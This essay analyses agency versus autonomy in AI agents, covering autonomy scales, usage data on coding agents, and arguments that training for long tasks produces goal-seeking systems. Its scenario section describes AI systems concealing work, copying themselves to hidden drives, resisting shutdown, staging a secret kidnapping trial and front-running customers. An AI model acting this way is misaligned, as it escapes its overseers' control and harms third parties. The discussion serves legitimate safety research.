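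Formosa and colleagues accept that a self-driving car has a basic "machine autonomy" that a remote-controlled car lacks, but they deny that any current AI system governs itself. In their view, AI systems resemble people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that they cannot examine and revise. People don't choose their upbringing either, so the argument depends on the claim that AI systems cannot revise their values. A language model can easily write a criticism of its own values, but the criticism, like the reasons it gives for its actions, may have no effect on what it does.

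*Operational autonomy* is how far a system runs without a user directing, approving or correcting its steps. Generating goals and governing oneself both concern whose aims the system acts on, so they belong together as *goal autonomy*, which is how far a system acts on goals that no person or organisation set or can revise. Self-government also requires a system to reflect on its goals, but a system could do damage by pursuing a goal that nobody gave it even if it never reflected on that goal. Learning, in Russell and Norvig's sense, is not a form of either kind of autonomy, although it is one way for a system to acquire a goal that nobody set.

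### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues grade operational autonomy by the user's role. To show how the grades differ, they imagine one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a computer it shares with the user. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

1. **Operator.** The user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code.
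2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide up the tasks. The user might hand over the reading and keep the data analysis. If the agent starts citing papers that don't exist, the user can take over its work.
3. **Consultant.** The agent does the planning and the work, but it asks the user which parts of the literature to explore and whether its references look reliable. The user can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no way to edit the work directly.
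4. **Approver.** The agent shows the user its plan for information only. It stops when it needs a password, hits a problem it can't solve or is about to do something consequential. Before it compiles the report, it proposes a format and waits for a yes or no.
5. **Observer.** The agent chooses the research questions, finds the data, does the analysis and delivers a finished report. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, but can't redirect it.

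The 25-hour Codex run doesn't fit neatly into one level. Choi mostly behaved like an observer but could have changed the agent's course, which an observer can't do. The run's level therefore depends on whether one grades what users are able to do or what they actually do.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can give a highly capable agent little autonomy by making it consult the user before every action, and can let a much weaker agent run alone if its task is simple enough.

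Developers can clearly restrict a capable agent, but it is harder to give useful autonomy to an incapable one. If they remove every approval step from an agent that isn't up to its task, it will fail without supervision. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy is worth giving an agent, but doesn't determine how much it gets.

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy by how much user involvement its developer designed it to have, but the test they propose measures how much involvement it needs. In this "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it counts as level 5 if it reaches the required score. If it doesn't, a helper gets more involved in each round until the agent passes, and the amount of help determines its level. A better model needs less help, so a company could raise its agent's level by installing a better model, without changing when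 the agent consults its user.

Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent operates. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or environment changed. But a low level wouldn't guarantee safety. They point out that an agent that can earn money on its own after a single easy approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. They also worry that users who have stopped paying attention will approve almost anything.

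### A scale borrowed from cars

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the levels of automation that engineers use for self-driving cars. Their scale describes the relationship between a system and its *principal*, which is the person, organisation or other system it acts for.

| Level | What the system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0, none | Acts only as the principal dictates | Dictates everything |
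| A.1, restricted | Carries out a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2, partial | Carries out a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
| A.3, intermediate | Performs most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4, high | Performs all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Maintains oversight for when those circumstances don't hold |
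| A.5, full | Performs all tasks | Nothing |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale measures how much of the work a system can do as well as its freedom from the principal's direction and oversight. Feng and colleagues try to separate the two. Suppose a company has an agent that could do an entire job alone, but makes it ask permission before each action. Feng and colleagues would give it a low level because of the approval rule. Its level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is unclear, because its abilities suggest a high level and the principal's constant involvement suggests a low one.

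The two scales also differ at the top: the user still has a log and an off-switch at level 5, while a system at A.5 operates without any oversight or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think A.5 is undesirable unless the system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned. Feng and colleagues think even level 5's risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for work so complex that a user's involvement would make the result worse.

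Neither scale measures where a system's goals come from, so an agent could reach the highest level of autonomy on both while doing exactly what someone asked it to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the ability to generate goals at the top of a separate scale for goal complexity.

### How long deployed agents run alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has some of the most detailed public data on operational autonomy. It reports how long Claude Code worked in each turn before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026.

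The length of these exceptional turns then fell somewhat. Anthropic offers two possible explanations: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined tasks at work. Jellyfish Research's higher figure for the same product measures sessions, not turns, so it isn't evidence of further growth. Choi's 25-hour run was more than 30 times as long as these turns.

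The length of the longest turns rose steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. Data on experience support this to some extent:

- People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.
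- People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch for problems, which would explain why both figures rise. However, people who reach 750 sessions may have been different from the start, and Anthropic notes that they may be attempting harder tasks, which need more human input. The agent also asks for approval by default, so some of the change may just come from people adjusting their settings.

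Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But people have good reason to supervise an agent that fails that often. Anthropic also warns that METR's estimate isn't directly comparable with its own measurements, because METR's hours are how long a task would take a person, not how long the model runs.

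The agent's own behaviour also affects how long it runs. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". On that view, the developer's design decisions only partly determine an agent's autonomy. Two people can give the same model in the same product very different amounts of freedom.

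Anthropic knows less about agents that other companies build on its models. It examined 998,481 individual tool calls. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks (67%) than on very simple ones (87%). Claude classified the calls and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower. Anthropic couldn't link the calls into sessions, so it couldn't tell how long these agents ran.

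A later report by Anthropic, based on about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, finds that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Many short turns could add up to 20 hours, so this figure measures how much people use the tool rather than how autonomously it works.

### Who retains authority

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, September 2026) proposes that an agent is autonomous only if no principal holds a *mandate* over it. A mandate is an authorisation to act on the principal's behalf, which the principal can revoke. If someone holds one, the agent is "delegated". For example, a self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. Under this definition, how long a system runs alone does not affect whether it is autonomous.

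Whether an agent is autonomous doesn't depend on where its goals came from. If a developer gives an agent all its goals and then gives up all authority over how it pursues them, the agent is autonomous. Owning an agent isn't enough to make it delegated. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, but a mandate covers what the agent may do on someone's behalf. The owner and the holder of the mandate can be different parties, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer who holds the mandate.

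Suppose a shop assigns an agent to adjust its prices. The agent runs for a month without anyone checking on it, though the shop's manager could withdraw the task at any time. It has very high operational autonomy, but on Ferreira's definition it isn't autonomous at all, because the shop still holds a mandate.

Now suppose that a developer gives a similar agent some money, tells it to trade however it likes and permanently gives up any authority over it. A company that owns the agent and runs it on its servers can still switch it off. Ferreira does count this agent as autonomous, although it is just as easy to stop as the first one. On this view, autonomy depends on whether anyone still has authority over what the agent does on their behalf, rather than on whether someone can stop it.

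This distinction is useful for deciding who is responsible. Ferreira holds that a delegated agent is answerable to its principal, while responsibility for an autonomous one rests with its owner. The distinction is less useful for predicting what an agent will do, because the pricing agent and the trading agent could have the same weights and behave the same way when given the same instructions.

Authority is also different from control. The shop's manager may be fully entitled to withdraw the task but find that the agent has copied itself to another computer and carries on. And even an agent that stays where it is may not be doing what its principal wants. Ferreira has a separate measure for this, called *agency loss*:

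agency loss = (value of the best authorised action) − (value of the action taken)

If the best action open to the pricing agent is worth 10 to the shop and it takes one worth 7, the loss is 3. Both values are judged by the mandate. Actions the shop never authorised count as violations, not losses.

Goal autonomy has to depend on whether anyone can in fact revise a system's goals, and not only on whether someone has the right to. If only the right mattered, an agent that had picked up its own aim in training, and served that aim whenever it could, would still count as delegated. It would be classed as an agent that does its job badly or breaks its rules, even though this is the kind of agent that most worries people who write about AI risk.

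### Norms of its own

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that language models lack autonomy in a still stronger sense, which comes from the study of living things. They require three conditions:

- *individuality*: the system produces or maintains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings;
- *normativity*: this activity gives the system norms of its own, so that things can go well or badly for it;
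- *interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of its interactions with its environment, and isn't merely pushed around by it.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. Because it has to keep this process going, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it. It also moves itself towards the sugar.

They argue that a language model meets none of these criteria. People maintain it, and nothing it does helps to keep it in existence. Its standards of success come from a loss function or a reward that others chose. It does nothing until prompted. Barandiaran and Almendros therefore call language models *automatic* rather than autonomous, because the models can carry out long and complicated operations without supervision but can't define their own norms. They accept that models with tools may already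 deserve to be called autonomous agents if that only means operational autonomy, or being good at completing sequences of tasks.

Tools, memory and planning mainly affect the condition of interactional asymmetry. A chatbot responds only to what the user types, whereas an agent that writes a plan, acts on it and reads the results is partly responding to its own text and to changes it made. Barandiaran and Almendros agree that such agents partly overcome the purely reactive nature of a language model, but they think the agents still fail the other two conditions because they don't maintain themselves and their plans serve someone else's task.

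One of their supporting observations now looks dated. They wrote that models never realise they have made a mistake unless someone prompts them, but Codex found and fixed its own errors for 25 hours. They could reply that getting better at correcting errors doesn't give a system norms of its own, since Choi set the standard Codex was failing to meet and told it to run the tests.

The argument gives good reason to doubt that today's models have anything at stake in what they do, but much weaker reason to expect them to behave safely. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of full autonomy may be a safety feature, because a system that could create its own norms might accept commands but would also be "open to revolt". But a system can work against what people want without having anything at stake. A chess program defends its king effectively, although losing the game does it no harm.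 If training gave an agent an aim its developers never intended, the agent could pursue that aim just as effectively. It would still fail the test of normativity, because the aim would have come from training and not from any effort to keep itself going.

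## Where agency and autonomy come apart, and the argument that runs them together

A system can choose its actions skilfully but wait for permission before each one, or run unattended for months while choosing almost nothing. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It does large volumes of sums in the background of an application without supervision, so it has high autonomy but low agency. They compare it with an agent that has many tools but asks its user for feedback before going on, which has more agency and less autonomy. Systems that are high in both or low in both are just as easy to find.

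| | Low operational autonomy | High operational autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low agency | A model that summarises a document someone pastes in, and leaves that person to do something with the summary | An agent that can only call a calculator and does sums in the background, unsupervised |
| High agency | An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback | Codex building a design tool for 25 hours while nobody approves its steps |

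The summariser is the lowest case in a scheme by Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, who write for public bodies and other regulated organisations. They treat agency and autonomy as separate design axes with five levels each. The autonomy levels are those of Feng and colleagues. The agency levels are new:

1. The system can only reason about text that someone gives it.
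2. It can use safe local tools, such as a program that checks a form for missing fields.
3. It can read outside sources but can't change them.
4. It can make changes that are easy to undo, such as writing a draft case note.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment or a final submission.

Safin and Balta name the two types of system that are high in either agency or autonomy but low in the other. A "Supertool" can make irreversible changes, but a person triggers every step. An "Autonomous Monitor" continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, but can't alter any official record.

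This scale measures reach. A Supertool that updates a database record when someone tells it to doesn't select anything. If agency is the capacity to select actions for their contribution to a goal, the Supertool has hardly any, and the monitor, which may have to decide what is worth reporting, has more. Reid and colleagues avoid this problem by using a separate term for reach, "action space", which covers an agent's tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. More tools can make a system more dangerous without making it better at choosing actions. Feng and colleagues also tie agency to tools, but their calculator agent belongs in the low-agency row on either definition, because it has almost nothing to choose when it does sums.

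Existing systems can also have more of one property than the other. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's 0-to-5 scales, AlphaGo scores 3 for autonomy and 2 for goal complexity, which is the closest of their dimensions to agency. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for autonomy and 3 for goal complexity. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI that keeps computer services running, describes a similar pair, in which one system does more reasoning and the other has more authority to act. The first, a "read-only investigator", chooses its own diagnostic queries but can't change anything. The second, a "bounded controller", can carry out one recovery action that people approved in advance, but has no general ability to diagnose faults.

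### One word for both

Even careful writers conflate agency and autonomy. In their section on autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that agency is best understood as "the capacity to perform actions without external direction or control". This definition equates agency with autonomy, although the rest of their paper treats autonomy as only one of agency's four dimensions.

Feng and colleagues cite *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) as an example of using "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably. Mitchell and colleagues write that AI agents may be "more or less autonomous (or agentic)" and rank them on a single scale. At the bottom, the program prints the model's output. Further up, the output decides which branch of the program runs, then which tool it uses, then whether it continues. At the top level, labelled "fully autonomous agent",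 the model writes and runs new code.

They prefer the word "autonomy" because philosophers usually explain agency through mental states such as beliefs and desires, which AI systems are not known to have. But their scale combines two questions. A coding agent that writes and runs new programs would fit the description of the top level even if a person had to approve each run. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", which would probably exclude an agent that needs this approval.

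Official documents also treat autonomy as part of agency. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines an AI agent as a general-purpose AI that makes plans, adapts while carrying out multi-step tasks, and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". A system that planned equally well but asked for approval would not qualify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "AI agency (autonomous action and planning)" among the capabilities that could help a system undermine human control.

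Companies agree more on using the word "autonomy" to define AI agents than on what it means. *Lost in Definition*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares leading firms' definitions and finds that autonomy is the only feature they all require. Yet IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, while McKinsey seems to count them as rudimentary agents. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale that reserves its top level, "AI as an agent", for fully autonomous AI. They add that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, so most would not qualify as agents on that scale.

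*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used products and counts a product as an agent only if it is autonomous. The best safeguard against misreading this requirement is a footnote explaining that autonomy here means only automation without a human in the loop, not "independent volition".

### Who gets the blame

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, say they use the terms agency and autonomy "almost interchangeably". They distinguish the two concepts, but autonomy is the only component of agency they mean to vary in their experiments, so more of one always comes with more of the other.

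Participants in the UK and the US read a short story in which a user and an AI system both contribute to a theft from bank accounts. They then rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 on several questions, including how much each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. In the first study, with 50 participants, the user tells the AI to make money and the AI decides to do it by hacking. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

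In the second study, about 160 people each got one of three versions of the story. In the "high agency" version, the AI concludes that money would increase its influence over society and sets out to get some.

| Level of "AI agency" | Who sets the goal | Who chooses hacking | Cause: AI / user | Blame: AI / user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | User | User | 62.2 / 82.0 | 47.4 / 86.7 |
| Medium | User | AI | 79.5 / 50.9 | 73.7 / 49.7 |
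| High | AI | AI | 78.1 / 48.0 | 73.2 / 49.4 |

Carro and Lagnado place the three versions on one scale, but the two steps between them change different things. The AI gains agency from low to medium, when it starts to choose the means, and goal autonomy from medium to high, when it starts to set the goal as well. The ratings change a great deal at the first step and hardly at all at the second, where Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference in how much participants thought the AI had caused the losses. Participants seem to have cared that the AI chose to commit a crime, but not whether it was also pursuing its own ends.

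There are reasons to be cautious about that reading. The user's conduct also changes at the first step, from ordering a crime to making an innocent request, and a small difference at the second step could go undetected in groups of just over 50 people. Another study divides the AI into a language model that plans the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carries it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the tool 79 for blame, the language model 70 and the user 28. If people blamed whatever chose the means, the language model should have received the most blame.

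Participants also held humans to a higher standard. When an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks, participants rated the person's blame at about 94 and the AI's at about 26. When the story also included the AI's developer, a company that had skipped its security tests or ignored the results, ratings of the user fell but those of the AI barely changed.

### The argument in four steps

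In a study of blame, using one word for two things makes the results harder to interpret. In an argument about what training will produce, it can hide a missing premise. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers will train AI systems to complete long-horizon tasks.
2. Training that succeeds at this produces systems with agency.
3. Systems with agency pursue goals that their principals neither set nor can revise.
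4. So training will produce systems that escape their principals' direction.

A closely related argument appears in *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on existential risk. It condenses a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith into two claims, that transformative AI will be agentic and that agentic systems of this kind will seek power. Carlsmith's own definition of agentic planning is undemanding. A system meets it if it uses a model of the world to make plans that serve some objective and then carries them out, regardless of who chose the objective.

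Step 2 requires nothing more than that. If a system can finish a task that takes hundreds of dependent steps, it plausibly selects many of them for their contribution to the result, whether or not a person approves each one. Step 3 requires goal autonomy. A shop's pricing agent may be very good at finding ways to raise profits and still switch to clearing old stock as soon as the manager asks. Its skill at finding ways to reach a goal does not imply that it has goals of its own, or that it will resist a change to the ones it was given.

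Agency and autonomy are easy to confuse when "autonomous" is used for both. The argument that training for long tasks produces autonomous systems, and that autonomous systems follow their own goals, uses the word in two senses. Both claims sound reasonable only because "autonomous" means able to act without direct human intervention in the first and having goals of one's own in the second. Both meanings are common in writing about risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the arguments and evidence, describes high autonomy as what lets AI systems act without direct human intervention. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler traces unease about autonomous AI to the idea of a superintelligence with "self-generated goals and interests" that diverge from ours. A 25-hour coding run is excellent evidence that a system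 can work without direct human intervention, but almost no evidence that it has goals of its own.

Carlsmith's 2021 report avoids this mistake by stating as a separate premise that it will be much harder to build planning systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. That premise may be false, but it is explicit, so people can argue about it. Carlsmith also warns that "muddyness about abstractions in this vicinity" is one of the most likely ways for arguments like this to mislead.

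With the three properties kept apart, the argument needs another step:

1. Developers will train AI systems to complete long-horizon tasks.
2. Training that succeeds at this produces systems with agency.
3. People will give many of these systems high operational autonomy, because checking every step is slow and expensive.
4. Some of these systems will have goals that nobody set, and people will be unable to revise them.
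5. So some systems will escape their principals' direction.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two ways it could come true. One is that even a harmless-looking goal can lead an agent to adopt dangerous subgoals. For example, an agent can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. The other is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training and testing but unintended behaviour after deployment.

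Neither an instrumental subgoal nor a misgeneralised goal threatens the principal's authority without a further assumption. A subgoal of staying switched on depends on the task, so it should disappear if the principal can cancel the task. It becomes a threat only if the agent acts to prevent the cancellation. A misgeneralised goal is one that nobody set, but people who notice it may be able to retrain the system. The worrying case is an agent that protects an unintended goal. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* includes an argument that combines them, namely that reinforcement learning from human feedback will encourage models to exploit errors in their rewards, develop misaligned goals and seek power to achieve them.

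### In defence of the loose usage

The distinction between agency and autonomy may not matter outside philosophy, since the products people call agents usually have both. The AI Agent Index reports that 24 of its 30 products were released or received major agentic updates in 2024 and 2025, and that autonomy levels rose in parallel. Browser agents now work at the top two of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. People also build agents in order to delegate work to them, and an agent that can plan 40 steps ahead is much less useful if a person has to approve every step.

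The loose usage, which treats autonomy as part of agency, also has academic precedent. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) cites a 2004 paper by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that makes autonomy one of three essential features of an artificial agent, along with interactivity and adaptability. Someone writing rules for a hospital that wants to buy an AI agent may have little use for a word that covers only some of its features.

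But Safin and Balta argue that the two properties trade off in practice, although they call their axes orthogonal. The more autonomously a system runs, the fewer chances people have to correct its errors, so an organisation that wants reliable results must limit what the system can do. Their diagram of this trade-off is a sketch that is not based on data, and it concerns a system's reach more than its ability to choose. The trade-off is still compatible with the trend in the Index, because an organisation may have to give up some of one property to get more of the other with today's model, and then get more of both when a better model arrives.

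*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the freedom a system is given may not match its abilities. Some systems have broad permissions but perform poorly on long tasks, while others are highly capable but work under close supervision. A product's autonomy can also change a good deal between design and deployment. Enterprise agents in the Index run at the two lowest autonomy levels during design and at levels 3 to 5 once deployed.

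The larger problem with this defence is that the Index measures automation, which is the wrong kind of autonomy. If products need less and less approval, people are delegating more, but that doesn't show whether any of the products has a goal its principal didn't set. Calling automation "autonomy" does little harm in a product catalogue, but it doesn't justify the inference from step 2 to step 3.

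### Following orders into autonomy

Another challenge to the distinction comes from imagined cases in which AI systems follow instructions and still cause the harms people associate with runaway machines. Four such cases, all set in 2028, range from ordinary negligence to the loss of almost everything.

In the first, a financial firm trains a language model to trade. The firm tells it to use only its allocated money but lets it see much of the firm's internal data. The model discovers that some of the best strategies involve trading ahead of the firm's own customers or using private conversations about companies that its colleagues aren't allowed to trade. People glance at the trades each day and see nothing obviously wrong, and nobody ever finds out how the model makes its moderate profit.

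This system has agency and a good deal of operational autonomy, but no goal autonomy, because the firm set the goal and could change it. The firm failed to say which ways of making money were off limits.

In the second case, a criminal group wants to blackmail a government into releasing a prisoner. It tells an AI system to develop a plan, keep it secret and present it before carrying it out. The system comes up with a kidnapping but isn't sure it would work, so it runs a trial. It forges emails, hires a cab company, explains the secrecy as preparation for a surprise party and has a stranger locked in a room. Then it reports that the plan is feasible. The group, which doesn't know that anyone is in the room, decides the plan is too risky, shuts the system down and erases the logs.

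The system acted on a subgoal of its own, since nobody had asked for a trial. But it never resisted its principals, and the off-switch worked. The victim would have been better off if the group could have seen what the system was doing. An approval rule that covers "the plan" gives little protection if the system can take drastic steps while preparing that plan.

In the third case, a team at an AI company is testing a partly trained model for weaknesses and asks it to build an autonomous version of itself. The model follows stories about such attempts from its training data, hiding its work and leaving a copy of itself on a drive, ready to start when there is an internet connection. The team reports that the attempt failed. Days later the copy starts up with the instruction to be autonomous and tries to work out what an autonomous AI would do. Since most countries have banned such systems,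 it infers that it must be malevolent, and it begins to hide, gather resources and plan for its survival.

In this case, an instruction produces goal autonomy. The team asked for an autonomous system, but nobody chose the copy's goals, and nobody can revise them because nobody knows it is running. The least convincing step is the model's inference that an autonomous AI would be malevolent. A model could just as well conclude that an autonomous AI would ask for help, and a well-trained model might refuse the team's request. But the case shows that a system could acquire its own goals after training even if it had none when training ended.

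The builders in the fourth case want a sentient machine, so they tell their system to be self-aware and choose its own goals. It chooses harmless ones at first, such as earning money and making its components more reliable, and it checks in with its builders. They approve when it starts building models to supervise itself. Three months later it rarely asks them anything, and they no longer know how to send it instructions, but it pays their company large dividends and they say nothing. It eventually gains control of nearly all the world's capital through a series of takeovers.

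This system never disobeys. Its builders give up their authority gradually and are pleased with the results for most of that time. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which they don't. It divides the active kind by whether someone designed or instructed the systems to do so. The third case is active and at least partly instructed, while the fourth begins as passive. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which enough disruption could take away by itself.

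One could conclude from the four cases that autonomy is mostly a distraction, since a system that follows orders can cause a catastrophe, and asking whether a disaster came from misuse or from the machine settles very little. This argument is persuasive about how much harm is possible. The firm's customers lose money and the stranger is locked in the room although neither system has goals of its own, so a company that has ruled out goal autonomy could still have systems that cause a disaster.

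The cases give much less support to the argument about training. In the last two, goal autonomy comes from someone's request, so an AI company could prevent both by not making such requests and training its models to reject them. If training for long tasks produces goals without anyone requesting them, that precaution won't be enough, because the model will have those goals even when every instruction is sensible.

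## Whether doing long tasks requires having long-run goals

If a system can't do long tasks without wanting something far off, companies that train for long tasks will get systems with long-run goals whether they ask for them or not. But "long-horizon" can refer to three different lengths of time:

- the *task horizon*, which is how long a task takes from start to finish;
- the *training horizon*, which is how far ahead training counts reward;
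- the *goal horizon*, which is how far off an outcome can be and still affect what the system chooses to do.

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an imaginary future AI system, Agent-3, whose task horizon is weeks but whose training horizon is mostly far shorter. Agent-3 can do engineering work for weeks without a break, though only a tiny share of its training tasks were that long. Most were much shorter, such as maths puzzles and coding challenges, but Agent-3 learned enough from them to manage the longer work.

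Neither of these determines its goal horizon. Suppose Agent-3 spends three weeks rewriting a company's payroll software. It could be aiming at any of several things:

| What Agent-3 is aiming at | Goal horizon |
|---|---|
| Passing the next automatic test | Minutes |
| Delivering payroll software that works | Three weeks |
| Getting as much reward as possible over its lifetime | Years |

An AI agent might write the same software whether or not it has long-run goals. Its other behavior would differ, because only an agent that cares about the years ahead has much reason to gather resources or influence that the job doesn't need.

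Current language models have short training horizons, since nothing that happens after an episode affects the reward, but their goals could still have longer horizons. Richard Ngo includes caring about distant effects among his six criteria for agency. He points out that some people hope to influence the world centuries from now, although evolution never selected anyone for caring about that. He expects developers to encourage the same kind of generalisation in AI, because a system that runs a company has to compare actions by their effects over years.

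### The case that long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same fact about a system. Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the post vague, but the argument has a clear structure:

1. Long tasks in a large and surprising world run into obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
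2. A system gets through such tasks reliably only if it finds another way to the same target after each obstacle.
3. A system that does this wants the target, in the behavioural sense of the word.
4. So a system that becomes good at long tasks will also come to want things.

Saying that a system wants something in the behavioural sense implies nothing about its feelings or internal workings. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares also treats wanting as a matter of degree. A chess program already wants checkmate a little in this sense, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent moves.

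Step 2 is plausible because persistence greatly affects a system's chance of finishing a long task. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of a problem that will ruin the task unless the system finds a way around it. If the system gets around half of these problems, its chance of finishing is 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If it gets around 90% of them, the chance is 37%, and at 99% it is 90%.

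*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* provides preliminary evidence in the same direction. It hypothesizes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie good performance on long tasks. Models' scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, which tests models on real software issues. But models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most things, so the correlation might be high even if adaptability had no special role.

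Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky have since written a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that makes a similar argument at greater length. On the book's website, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* argues from human history that although plenty of individuals give up at the first difficulty, tenacious people and institutions are behind humanity's big achievements in science and engineering. Since this includes institutions, the tenacity might belong to an organisation rather than to any one mind in it.

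The argument so far doesn't imply that a system will want anything its users would object to. Soares separately claims that the target a system pursues needn't be the one its developers trained it to reach, though he admits that his post gives even less support for this. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting good food, warmth and friends, and they invented birth control when they could. Another page on the book's website gives the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red. The AI might care about red barns, or it might like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks, and it would paint the barn in any of these cases.

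If both claims are right, developers who train a system to do long tasks will get one that is very good at overcoming obstacles to a goal they didn't choose, including their own attempts to shut it down.

### Two senses of "want"

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suggested in a comment on the post that if a model is good at answering "Which action would do most to bring about X?", we could ask it the same question about a different outcome, Y. If its advice is equally good, the model is good at predicting the effects of actions, but its answers don't show that X is its goal.

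A goal is *assigned* if a different prompt would replace it, and *persistent* if the system carries it from task to task, whoever is instructing it. Soares says that overcoming obstacles amounts to wanting. Wanting in this sense requires only an assigned goal, and Christiano thinks nobody disputes that language models can pursue those. A model that has the right tools and is told to achieve X will often find ways around obstacles. But arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants or discover it by testing, and that requires a persistent goal. Christiano calls it a sleight of hand to show that AIs want things in Soares's sense and then draw conclusions that require persistent goals. The word "autonomous" can hide the same kind of gap in the four-step argument about training.

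Choi's 25-hour Codex run supports Christiano here. Something has to keep a long task directed at its goal, but it doesn't have to be the model's weights. In this run it was largely the text files, which Choi could have rewritten at any time.

Still, a goal that is easy to replace between tasks might be hard to replace during one. A different commenter compares some human goals to a business that makes apple pies. People start the business when it can make a profit and close it when it can't, but while it is profitable they work around most of the problems that come up. Similarly, an agent could be equally willing to work on X today and Y tomorrow, yet resist someone who tried to switch it from X to Y halfway through. Christiano's test should therefore include changing the target in the middle of a task.

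Christiano thinks AI systems may still come to have dangerous wants, because a system that gets high reward in many different situations is likely to want reward itself, or something that reliably went along with reward in training. This becomes more likely as models become more competent, but it has no special connection with long tasks. So every new model, including one that only answers short questions, provides some evidence about whether AI systems will have such wants, and people who expected them to should already be somewhat less confident.

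Kokotajlo, who took part in the same discussion, defended Soares by separating the question of whether systems that can do long tasks will want things from the question of whether people will be able to see and control what those systems want. Kokotajlo agreed that a system that wanted only what its prompt told it to want would be very safe, but said it would still want something. In the title of his post, Soares does not claim that the wants would be hidden or uncontrollable.

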